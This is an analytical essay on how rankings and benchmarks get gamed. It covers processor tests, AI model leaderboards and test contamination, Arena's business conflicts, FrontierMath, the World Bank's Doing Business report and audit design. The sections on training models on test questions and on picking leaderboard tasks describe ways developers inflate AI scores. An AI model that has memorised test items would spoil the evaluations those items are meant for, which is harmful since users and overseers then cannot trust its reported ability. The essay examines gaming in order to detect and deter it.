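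The defense is reasonable for large differences in rank. A family with no other information would learn something from the gap between a college in 10th place and one in 200th, and one false figure with a weight of 8% is unlikely to reverse their order. The defense is much weaker for neighboring ranks, where a false figure or a new formula can change the order. The University of Texas at San Antonio rose 92 places in 2023, a jump that U.S. News attributed to its new method.

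U.S. News could publish the same data without a numbered list, and Thaddeus recommends government websites that let applicants compare colleges on whatever matters to them. Luca and Smith's results suggest that far fewer people would act on the data in that form. That would make false reporting less profitable, but U.S. News would also have a much less popular product.

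## Processor tests and AI question sets known in advance

Phone and chip makers have raised their scores on speed tests without misstating any facts, unlike a university that reports false class sizes. Their products did run the tests at the reported speeds, but the makers knew the tests in advance and prepared for them in ways that did little for the programs their customers use.

### Phones that recognized the test

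In April 2026 UL Solutions, which publishes the 3DMark graphics tests, removed Nubia's RedMagic 11 Pro and 11 Pro+ phones from its rankings. In UL's tests, the phones had scored up to 24% higher on the public 3DMark app than on a disguised copy, according to Android Authority's *Nubia defends the ethics of REDMAGIC 11 Pro benchmark manipulation* (2026). The two apps do the same work, so the phones must have been recognizing the public one.

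A phone normally slows down as it heats up. Android Authority's *That's not cool* (2026) reports that a Japanese-language YouTube channel measured peaks of about 55°C in the public app and 40°C in the disguised one. The phone could not complete a stress test in the public app but finished the same test in the disguised one.

Nubia replied that the performance was real and that owners could get it in any app by turning on settings such as "Diablo Mode". But UL found that the phones switched to the faster behavior by default when they detected 3DMark, and found no way to turn this off. UL Benchmarks' *UL delists MediaTek-powered phones with suspect benchmark scores*, about an earlier case, explains that UL allows fast modes that users can choose, as long as they are off by default. That rule seems sensible because most owners never change such settings, and the score should describe the phone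 as they will use it.

Phone makers have long gamed tests they knew in advance. In the MediaTek case, phones recognized UL's PCMark app by name and turned on a hidden "Sports Mode". In 2018 UL delisted several Huawei phones that had scored up to 47% higher on public tests than on private versions, according to Engadget's *Huawei was caught cheating on phone benchmarks (updated)*. A Huawei executive defended the practice by saying that "others do the same testing". If he was right, an honest maker's phones would have looked worse than its rivals' even if they were just as good. According to AnandTech's *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour*, the extra speed also used more power and made the chips less efficient.

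Disguising the app is an easy way to catch a phone that games the test by reacting to the app's name, and the result is hard to dispute. A disguise would not expose a product tuned to the test's tasks, because those stay the same whatever the app is called.

### One program out of ten

Intel's compiler contained an optimization of this second kind. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions a processor can run, and a better translation makes the program run faster on the same chip. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a nonprofit whose members include hardware and software companies, universities and researchers. Its CPU 2017 tests measure how fast a computer runs a set of programs, most of them based on real applications.

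In early 2024 SPEC attached a note to thousands of CPU 2017 results, stating that Intel's compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one program, xalancbmk, which converts documents from one format to another. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports more than 2,600 affected results, mostly for servers with Intel's Sapphire Rapids chips. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reports over 2,500.

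SPEC said in a note that it would "no longer publish results using this optimization" and would keep the old ones "for historical reference". News reports called the results invalidated, which is stronger than SPEC's wording. The note does not use the term "non-compliant", SPEC's formal label for results that break its rules, and the scores are still on the page.

One of these results, for a server made by xFusion and published by SPEC (2023), shows how much a single program can matter. The server received a separate score for each of ten programs, and the overall score of 282 is their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product:

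$$\text{overall} = (r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_{10})^{1/10}$$

If one program runs *f* times as fast, the overall score rises by a factor of *f*<sup>1/10</sup>. Tom's Hardware, citing the news site Phoronix, reports that the optimization could raise the overall score by 9%. For one program out of ten to have that effect, it would have to run

$$1.09^{10} \approx 2.4 \text{ times as fast.}$$

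At that rate, xFusion would have scored about 190 on xalancbmk without the optimization, instead of 449, and its overall score would have been about 259.

ServeTheHome found a similar pattern by comparing two servers. One used an older Intel chip and the affected compiler, and the other used a newer, faster chip with nearly identical cores and a compiler without the optimization. The newer server scored higher on nine of the ten programs but clearly lower on xalancbmk. This is only one pair of servers, but the missing optimization is the most plausible reason a faster chip would score lower on that program alone.

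Because SPEC uses a geometric mean, doubling the score on any one of the ten programs raises the overall score by 7.2%. With an ordinary average, doubling xFusion's lowest program score, 149, would have added 4.7%, while doubling its highest, 580, would have added 18.1%. A company looking for an easy gain would have concentrated on the programs that already had high scores.

Server makers, including xFusion, ran many of these tests with a compiler Intel supplied. They could have followed the instructions in good faith and still published a misleading score. The xFusion result first appeared in April 2023, and SPEC's page with the warning dates from January 2024. ServeTheHome notes that Intel had removed the optimization from its compiler by then.

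### Rules for a test that everyone knows

SPEC gives testers its programs' source code, so it relies on rules about how they may prepare rather than on secrecy. Under its rules for the newer CPU 2026 tests, testers generally may not change the code, and the programs must produce correct answers. Testers run each program three times and report the median, or twice and report the slower run, so they can't report only the fastest. They must also describe every setting that affects speed and use products that customers can get.

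SPEC requires testers to publish a "base" score, for which they must use the same compiler settings for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language, with a few exceptions. They can also publish a "peak" score, for which they can choose settings for each program separately. When both scores are published, a customer can see how much of a computer's speed depends on tuning that few people would do for their own software.

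None of this would have stopped Intel's optimization, which was built into the compiler and did not need a special setting. To prevent that kind of tuning, SPEC's CPU 2017 rules required an optimization to help a wider class of programs than the tests themselves, but SPEC admitted in the rules that it is "sometimes hard to draw an exact line" between legitimate and test-specific tuning.

The 2026 rules are more exact and ban "benchmark specials", methods tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written software. A method counts as a benchmark special if it recognizes the test by name, or if it depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC program before compilation. A company can defend a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independent, real-world program by more than 1.75%. The speedup is measured by comparing the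 median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten with it off. If both sides can prove their case, or neither can, SPEC weighs less definite evidence, such as whether the method also helps other kinds of code.

The 1.75% threshold is low. A method that makes a test program 2.4 times as fast could pass by making one outside program 2% faster, provided it didn't rely on forbidden information. A method that passes has some use elsewhere, but customers may get far less than the gain in the score.

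SPEC relies heavily on competitors to enforce its rules. Its committee reviews results before they appear on its website, but review is optional for results published elsewhere. Any member can demand the full record of such a result, which the tester must supply within ten working days. SPEC can order a new test or mark a result non-compliant. However, it states that its CPU tests have no independent auditor and that it assumes testers are honest.

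MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware run by the industry group MLCommons, uses audits. In its "closed" division, companies have to run the same AI model to a required accuracy, so they can't gain speed by substituting an easier one. They submit their code and settings, and competitors review the results before publication. The rules ban systems from detecting the test or storing answers for reuse. One check sends the same query repeatedly, because a system that has stored the answer will speed up.

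SPEC also replaces its programs from time to time. The CPU 2026 tests no longer include xalancbmk, and the suite that corresponds to the one xFusion ran has 14 programs instead of ten. Speeding up one program by a factor of 2.4 would now raise the overall score by about 6% instead of 9%. SPEC planned to stop accepting CPU 2017 results for its website six months after announcing the new tests, so companies can't keep competing on programs they have had years to study.

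### Three ways to prepare an AI model

AI developers have more ways to prepare for a test than chip makers do, because a model learns from whatever text they give it. They can train the model on the test questions or on close imitations of them, or try many tests and publish only the favorable results. Most AI question sets have no rules like SPEC's to distinguish acceptable preparation from cheating.

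A model can be trained on test questions by accident, because public questions leak into training text. One way to detect this is to give the model the start of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Given the first 60% of each problem in a public set called MATH-500, the model completed more than half of them word for word. It completed none this way in a set published after its release.

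Some of the best evidence on models newer than that one, which dates from 2024, comes from the developer OpenAI. In February 2026 it explained why it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in public software projects. All the leading models it examined, including its own, could reproduce the original human fix or specific details of the problem for some tasks. This shows that their training data included some of the material. It doesn't show whether anyone included it deliberately or how much it raised their scores.

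Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company meant to train on test answers, because companies keep their training data secret. Gordienko and colleagues write that gaming of benchmarks by leading developers is documented, but they cite Singh and colleagues' work on Arena, which mostly concerns private testing and unequal access to data. That work is much weaker evidence of deliberate training on the answers to a fixed test.

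A developer can remove every test question from its training data and still train on thousands of questions like them. In 2023, Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on reworded MMLU questions, which raised its score to about the level of GPT-4, then one of the best models in the world. A filter that searches for matching text would not have caught the reworded questions.

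In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) repeat a common suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench tasks, but they give no figures for how often this happens or how much it helps. Singh and colleagues' experiment with Arena conversations is better evidence that such training can raise scores, though not of what companies do.

**Choosing which results to report.** This requires no special training at all. Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of winning on each of 20 independent tests. The chance that a particular one wins at least ten is

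$$\sum_{k=10}^{20} \binom{20}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 59\%.$$

More often than not, an AI model's developer could publish ten accurate comparisons and win every one by choosing which tests to report. Meta's launch of Llama 4 is the best-documented recent case of such selective reporting. It is hard to say how common the practice is, because outsiders don't see the tests that developers leave out.

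SPEC limits selective reporting by requiring a result for every program in a suite, although a company can still withhold a disappointing overall score. An AI leaderboard that runs the tests itself can publish every result.

### Tasks as voters

Even if a leaderboard requires developers to report every result, a developer can train on part of the test. Gordienko and colleagues used voting theory to calculate how large that part would have to be. They treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. The models' scores on a task determine how they rank on it, and the leaderboard combines these rankings or scores into a final order.

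Training a model on a task resembles bribing a voter to move one candidate to the top of the ballot and leave the others in the same order, which election theorists call shift bribery. The developer either includes the task in training or doesn't, so the cost is all-or-nothing and does not depend on how many places the model gains.

Here is an invented example with five tasks and four models. Model A scores 58% on every task, B scores 56%, C scores 54% and the target model, T, scores 50%. When T's developer includes a task in training, T's score on that task rises to 100% and nothing else changes. A's average and median stay at 58%.

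| Tasks trained on | T's average score | T's median score | Tasks on which T beats A | Average share of rivals T beats | Average share of rivals A beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 1 | 20% | 93% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 2 | 40% | 87% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% | 3 | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 100% | 4 | 80% | 73% |

If the leaderboard ranks models by average score, T comes first after training on one task, even though it is still the worst of the four models on the other four tasks. To come first, T must train on three tasks if the leaderboard uses the median or the majority rule, and on four if it uses the mean win rate, which is the average share of rivals a model beats.

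The average is easy to game because a very large gain on one task can make up for small deficits everywhere else. T starts 8 percentage points behind A on average, or 40 points in total over five tasks, and a single task gives it 50. In general, the number of tasks needed is the smallest *k* for which

$$G_{(1)} + G_{(2)} + \dots + G_{(k)} \geq m \times d$$

where *m* is the number of tasks, *d* is the target's deficit in average score, and *G*<sub>(1)</sub>, *G*<sub>(2)</sub> and so on are the possible gains, largest first. Under the mean win rate, the most that T can gain from one task is to go from beating nobody to beating everybody, and scoring 100% counts for no more than scoring 59%.

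### What share of a real test a developer would need

The researchers applied this method to MMLU, with 22 models, and to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models. For each model, they calculated the smallest number of tasks that would put it first. The table gives the median across models.

| How the leaderboard combines scores | MMLU subjects needed, out of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed, out of 24 |
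|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority rule | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean win rate was the hardest to game on both tests. But a typical model in these lists is well behind the leader, and a developer near the top is more likely to try gaming and closer to succeeding. The researchers therefore also counted the models that could reach first place with five tasks or fewer.

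On MMLU, the figure was 14%, or three of the 22 models, when models were ranked by average score. Under the majority rule and the mean win rate, it was 5%, or one model, which must be the one already in first place. So neither rule would have let any other developer win with so little training on the test. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 14% runs from 0% to 32%.

On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models could have reached first place with five tasks when the leaderboard used averages, compared with 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under the majority rule. The majority rule may have been slightly safer near the top of the leaderboard, although the confidence intervals overlap.

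The researchers also proved that finding the smallest set of tasks under the mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every possible leaderboard. This offers little practical protection, because standard software solved the problem exactly for both of these tests, and a slightly larger set may be good enough for a developer.

The calculation makes gaming look easier than it is because it assumes that training on a task always produces a perfect score and never makes the model worse at anything else. Leaked questions may improve a score only partly and can harm other abilities, so developers would probably have to train on more tasks than calculated. The ranking of the rules is more useful than the exact percentages.

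Under the mean win rate, a model's score also depends on which other models are in the table, so adding or removing a competitor can change the order of two models whose answers have not changed. HELM, a set of AI evaluations run at Stanford, originally used the mean win rate, but a new version in 2025 used average scores, partly for this reason. The majority rule avoids the problem for any two models, but it can produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Neither test had such a circle at the top.

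Under all four rules, a single task can also distort the overall score less than a single program can distort a SPEC score. This is because a model can't score above 100% on a task, but there is no fixed limit to how much faster a program can run.

### When practice brings real ability

Developers can reply that training on tasks like those in a test is often just good training. A model that practices fixing thousands of software bugs may get better at fixing bugs that no benchmark contains. A student who works through old exam papers similarly learns some of the subject as well as the exam's format. Gordienko and colleagues distinguish this practice, which other researchers call "training on the test task", from training on the test questions themselves.

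The reply is reasonable, and it means that a model's resemblance to a specialist in the test is not enough to show gaming. What matters is whether the improvement carries over to other work:

| What the model has learned | Original test questions | New questions of the same type | Same skill in real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers | Improves | Little change | Little change |
| The test's format | Improves | Improves | Little change |
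| The skill | Improves | Improves | Improves |

Some organizers use a held-out test, whose questions they keep secret from developers, because new questions can expose memorized answers. But a model that has learned only the test's format will also do well on new questions in the same format. In a coding test, for example, it might have learned how large the fixes usually are and which kinds of bug come up. Detecting this requires a different kind of task, such as fixing bugs in a company's private software, described as its engineers would describe them.

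A model can score lower on new questions because they are harder, even if it did not memorize the public ones. Suppose a model gets 85% on 500 public questions and 75% on 500 new ones. If older models, trained before the public questions existed, also score 8 points lower on the new set, greater difficulty can explain 8 points of the 10-point drop. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points from chance alone, so the remaining 2 points would not be evidence of memorization.

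The most direct evidence would come from SPEC's method of switching the disputed technique on and off. A developer could train two copies of a model with the same budget, one with the test-like practice and one with ordinary data instead, and compare them on real work. If the practice raised the benchmark score by 20 points and the share of real bugs fixed by 15 points, it would be fair to call most of the gain real. If the share of bugs fixed rose by only 1 point, the model would have improved only slightly despite its much higher score.

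The experiment by Singh and colleagues with Arena data had this design but lacked a good outside measure. Only the developers can run such a comparison for the largest models, since nobody else has the training data or could afford to train the second copy. Outsiders can instead tune every model on the same practice questions before testing, which reduces the advantage of a developer that has already done so.

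## When the ranked pay the ranker

Arena ranks AI models and sells services to the companies that build them, so a developer that wants a higher rank can be one of Arena's customers.

### From student project to $3.1 billion company

Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, where students compared ChatGPT with open models from Berkeley and Stanford by asking people which gave the better answer. Anastasios Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, describes this in Frontier Systems' *Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena*. He says in Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision* (2026) that the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia gave the project grants before its founders had committed to starting a business.

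The founders incorporated LMArena, as the company was then called, in April 2025, according to the research firm Sacra. In its announcement, the company said it hadn't fully worked out a business model. It promised that its leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider".

In September 2025, LMArena launched a paid service called AI Evaluations. LMArena says customers get an analysis of how models perform with its users, samples of the underlying feedback, and agreed delivery times. The investor Felicis writes that "the world’s leading model developers" use the service. Other businesses buy it too, and the public revenue figures don't show how much comes from developers.

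| Date | Annualized revenue | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Paid service not yet launched | $100 million | About $570 million |
| January 2026 | $30 million | $150 million | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $100 million | | |
| October 2026 | More than $100 million | $200 million | $3.1 billion |

The first valuation is an estimate based on a Reuters report that the January figure was triple that of about eight months earlier. The June revenue comes from Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and the October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

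Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. Constantin reports that Arena's chief executive acknowledges the income depends on customers' usage and is not recurring. A large customer unhappy with Arena could presumably cut its spending quickly.

None of the named investors in the October round is a major AI developer, but some of them own shares in developers. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures co-led the round. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025. Each firm could gain if models from the developer it backed ranked higher, though there is no sign that either has tried to influence the leaderboard.

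### Why Arena says it can't sell ranks

Angelopoulos argues that neutrality is in Arena's financial interest. "If we're not neutral, then nobody will believe us," he told Frontier Systems, adding that the business would then have no value. He was speaking to a friendly interviewer, Anjney Midha, who had helped set up Arena and been its first chief executive.

The argument is a good one against openly selling ranks. It is weaker against a small favor that outsiders would probably never notice. Suppose a developer that spends $10 million a year threatens to leave unless Arena quietly helps its model, and suppose that exposure would halve Arena's value, a loss of $1.55 billion. If Arena's owners care only about the $10 million, the favor loses money on average once the chance of exposure exceeds

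$$\frac{10}{1{,}550} \approx 0.6\%.$$

But investors valued Arena at about 31 times its annualized revenue. At that multiple, keeping the customer adds $310 million to the company's value, and the threshold rises to

$$\frac{310}{1{,}550} = 20\%.$$

The second figure is probably too high, because investors may pay less for revenue that can disappear. Still, a fast-growing company stands to lose much more than a year's fees when a customer leaves, so concern for its reputation protects the ranking less than the first calculation suggests.

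Credit-rating agencies also depend on their reputations and take fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. The need to protect their reputations did not prevent this, although bad forecasts also contributed to the high grades.

Angelopoulos told Latent Space that he thinks of the public leaderboard as "a charity" and a "loss leader". The second description fits better, because the leaderboard's fame helps Arena sell evaluations. That gives the company a reason to protect the leaderboard's credibility but also to play down its weaknesses. In the Frontier Systems interview, for example, Angelopoulos said Arena "provably" doesn't have the overfitting problem of a fixed test. New questions prevent a model from memorizing an answer key, but they don't prevent false votes or stop developers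 from tuning models to voters' tastes.

### Whether payment has changed a rank

No public evidence shows that a payment has changed a model's rank on Arena. Singh and colleagues complained about private testing before Arena launched its paid service, so their complaints aren't evidence that anyone bought a better score.

Arena has rules against the most obvious ways of buying a ranking. Angelopoulos says that developers can't pay to add a model to the leaderboard or remove it. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, once Arena begins testing a public model, it will not stop the test and will publish the score. Customers can still withdraw an unreleased version.

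Outsiders can check little of this. Arena has published the software that calculates its rankings, and says anyone can audit the leaderboard using the data it releases. But in its January 2026 funding announcement, LMArena reported 50 million new votes and only 145,000 newly released battles, about 0.3% as many. If the released data included 500 battles for a model, the 95% margin of error on its win rate would be about 4.4 percentage points, or 30 Arena points. If Arena favored that model by 7 Arena points, enough to change first place in November 2026, outsiders couldn't detect it. They also can't tell from the released votes whether Arena was right to exclude other votes.

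Money could affect ranks without anyone altering a vote. For example, when Arena has no room for more private tests, somebody has to decide which developers wait, and could favor those that pay. LMArena promises "no preferential treatment", but a record of requests and waiting times for paying and nonpaying developers would be better evidence.

The paid service can also raise a customer's rank by helping it build a better model. Angelopoulos says the service is meant to show developers where their models fail, especially compared with competitors' models. This gives richer developers an advantage on the leaderboard, although it isn't a sale of ranks. Arena has promised flexible prices for nonprofits and developers of open-weight models, which may reduce that advantage.

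Arena also pays developers the cost of running their models on its site, with what Angelopoulos calls standard enterprise discounts. A special discount for Arena would be another way for a developer to gain influence, so it would help if Arena published the terms.

### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath, a difficult math benchmark, and then announced a record score on it. The research organization Epoch AI published the benchmark in November 2024. Its problems were original and could take a specialist hours or days, and the best models then available solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support at around the same time.

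Some mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark learned of OpenAI's role only then. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, admitted on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that this had been a mistake. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. It had told only some contributors that an AI lab was providing funding, and had not named the lab.

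OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Outsiders could not verify that promise, and OpenAI had an interest in a high score.

In a statement later that month, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions would make it harder to train on the answers, although a company with enough money could hire mathematicians to solve the problems. Epoch AI also promised to tell future contributors more clearly who was paying and who would have access to their work.

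Epoch AI then ran its own tests and found in April 2025 that the released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems, compared with the 25% announced in December. This doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers. Epoch AI used a newer version of the problem set, OpenAI may have given the model more computing time in its own test, and an OpenAI employee said that the released model was tuned more for speed and everyday use. As with Llama 4, some of the gap arose because the developer's launch result came from a different model than the one released to the public.

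For a later set of even harder problems, called Tier 4, Epoch AI kept 20 unpublished problems from OpenAI and gave it the other 28 with solutions. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, the results were the opposite of what one would expect from memorization:

| Tier 4 problems | Solved by GPT-5.2 Pro | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had the solutions | 5 of 28 | 18% |
| Epoch AI kept them secret | 10 of 20 | 50% |

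The secret problems may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that access gave OpenAI no advantage. But there is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated on FrontierMath, and a secret set lets readers check a suspicion instead of relying on trust. Epoch AI could have avoided much of the suspicion by having such a set and disclosing who paid before OpenAI announced its first score.

### How the World Bank changed its own ranking

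The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their laws made it to run a company. By 2020 it covered 190 economies, and governments advertised a rise in the ranking to foreign investors. Many of those governments were also shareholders, borrowers or paying customers of the World Bank.

In August 2020 the World Bank paused the report because of irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. A review that December found altered data for four countries and recalculated their ranks:

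| Edition | Country | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | 78 | 85 |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | 62 | 63 |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 16 | 16 |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | 34 | 28 |

The World Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose September 2021 report described how the changes for China and Saudi Arabia came about. China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition and 85th in a draft of the next one. The bank was then seeking more capital from its shareholders and expected China to play an important part. Chinese officials complained about the ranking, and aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the *Doing Business* team how to improve it. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, also became involved.

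According to WilmerHale, the team first considered changing the method, for example by including data from Hong Kong. It eventually changed answers in China's data about starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. These changes raised China's score by about one point and returned the country to 78th place. The team had looked for judgments it could revise in the desired direction, much as a bank could pick a convenient LIBOR figure from the range of honest estimates.

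Georgieva denied pressuring anyone to alter data. By then she headed the International Monetary Fund. Its board reviewed the allegations and kept her in the job, saying the evidence did not show she had acted improperly.

WilmerHale found that a different official, Simeon Djankov, had pushed for the Saudi changes. The draft of the 2020 edition listed Jordan as the most improved country, and the altered data put Saudi Arabia ahead of it. That was probably the main benefit of the changes, since Saudi Arabia's overall rank moved by only one place, but the table of corrected ranks doesn't show it. Employees told the investigators they had feared retaliation if they challenged Djankov, who had helped create *Doing Business*.

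The World Bank ended the report on September 16, 2021. It cited the findings of its reviews and said trust in its research was vital to its work. A panel of outside experts had also objected that the bank was scoring countries while selling them advice on how to improve their scores. Arena has much the same combination of products, but its scores come from users' votes rather than employees' answers to legal questions.

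No country had to pay for a particular rank. Managers who wanted China's support for the capital increase had more power than the employees who compiled the data, and those employees knew what their superiors wanted. Something similar could happen at an AI ranking company if a salesperson asked the data team to recheck an important customer's low score. The team might find a real error, but if it rechecks only the scores that important customers dislike, its corrections will raise those customers' ranks on average.

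### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured how much a change in who pays would improve honesty, which the cases of Arena, FrontierMath and *Doing Business* can't show. They studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in 2013, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

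Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their air and water emissions each year. Each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. The auditor sent the results to the state's pollution regulator, which could order a factory with very high readings to close. An auditor who reported such readings could expect to lose the customer.

The researchers worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

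| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated | Fixed, enough to cover real measurements |
| Repeat measurements | Not part of the system | A random sample of each auditor's readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

For the repeat measurements, independent engineers visited a factory soon after an audit and measured the same pollutants at the same place. The researchers made similar visits to factories under the old system to compare false reporting in the two groups.

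Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. The repeat measurements found that 59% did. Emissions vary from day to day, but that variation should not make the first reading lower so consistently. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the repeat measurements, so some auditors had probably invented their figures.

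Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such reports by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at factories they had been randomly assigned than at those that had hired them. More honest people taking the new jobs therefore can't explain the improvement.

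Factories under the new system also polluted less. The researchers measured emissions at both groups after the experiment and found that the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a modest change relative to the large differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, who had the most reason to fear the regulator once it received accurate reports.

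The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. A fixed fee from a central pool might achieve little if factories could still choose their auditors, because an auditor with a reputation for low readings would get more work. Random assignment alone might not be enough either, since an auditor could save money by inventing a reading that nobody would check. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its rules.

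### The auditors AI companies will hire

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement puts into practice voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

Each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay the bill. The arrangement resembles Gujarat's old system in both respects. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass the client, even if it never reports anything it knows to be false. It could test fewer systems, accept a doubtful explanation or describe a serious problem mildly.

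AI auditors could depend more on each client than auditors did in Gujarat, where there were hundreds of factories to audit. If an AI auditor has two equally large clients and offends one of them, it may lose half its income. A large accounting firm with thousands of other customers could better afford to lose a contract, though it might know less about AI.

The 80% figure should not be applied to AI companies. Gujarat's auditors measured things like dust in the air, which an engineer could return and measure again. Auditors of an AI company may also have to judge whether its security is good enough or its staff are free to report problems, and two honest experts could disagree. Repeat checks would be most useful for the parts of an audit that produce a number or a definite answer, just as repeated runs catch cheating in processor tests. For example, a second team could check whether a monitoring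 system records everything the company says it records.

The auditors will also need standards to audit against, but the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company could therefore choose an auditor partly for the auditor's views on what the standards should require.

Gujarat's reforms could be adapted without making taxpayers pay for the audits. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign each one a qualified auditor at a fixed fee. Because few firms are qualified, the body would have to exclude those with a conflict of interest and then choose at random among the rest. A different firm could repeat part of each audit. The companies would probably object to sharing their most valuable secrets with an auditor they had not chosen. That concern is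 reasonable, but they could still insist on strict security rules.

Accurate reports may have less effect on AI companies than they had on Gujarat's worst polluters. Those factories faced a regulator that could shut them down, whereas the AI companies' commitments are voluntary. If nobody outside a company reads its audit or can act on it, an honest auditor will mainly help managers who already wanted to know about the problems.

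## Designs that make gaming harder or less profitable

An auditor can catch a company that reports a false figure, but a developer that enters five copies of one model hasn't misreported anything. To discourage that, the organizer has to change how the ranking works. A useful design makes gaming less likely to succeed, reduces the reward for it, makes it more expensive, or increases the risk of a penalty.

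### Why an extra copy is a lottery ticket

A second copy of a model gives its developer a second chance at a lucky score. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. In their simplest example, *n* developers each enter one model and all the models are equally good, so each has a 1 in *n* chance of finishing first. If one developer enters *k* copies, its chance becomes

$$\frac{k}{k + n - 1}.$$

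With 20 developers, two copies raise the chance from 5% to 9.5%, and five copies raise it to 21%.

An extra copy also affects the other models, because they are now compared with it. This can help or hurt the developer that entered it, but the effect becomes small when there are many models and votes. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, another copy benefits any developer whose model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a leaderboard the developer cares about.

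To estimate the size of the benefit, they simulated Arena's leaderboards as they stood on January 1, 2026, treating the published scores as the models' true strengths. On the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, where each pair of models averaged fewer than 30 votes, one extra copy lifted some models by about eight places. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. They were also small for the very best models, partly because a model in second place can rise only one place, though that rise can decide a bet on which model finishes first.

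### Making developers pick their winner first

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, under which each developer submits a ranking of its own models. If the votes put two of them in the opposite order, both get the lower score. With more than two models, the rule is

$$\text{corrected score of } j = \min\{\text{scores of } j \text{ and of every model its developer ranked above } j\}.$$

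Suppose a developer enters two identical copies, X and Y, each with a true strength of 1,480, and ranks X first. For simplicity, suppose also that each copy's score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low.

| Votes give X | Votes give Y | Developer's best score, ordinary rule | Developer's best score, You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,490 | 1,490 | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| 1,490 | 1,470 | 1,490 | 1,490 |
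| 1,470 | 1,490 | 1,490 | 1,470 |
| 1,470 | 1,470 | 1,470 | 1,470 |
| Average | | 1,485 | 1,480 |

The second copy, Y, adds 5 points on average under the ordinary rule. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, it adds nothing, because the developer's best score is always X's score. To benefit, the developer would have to guess in advance which copy will be lucky. Arena doesn't need to know that X and Y are copies. This is useful because developers keep their models secret and could alter a copy slightly to disguise it.

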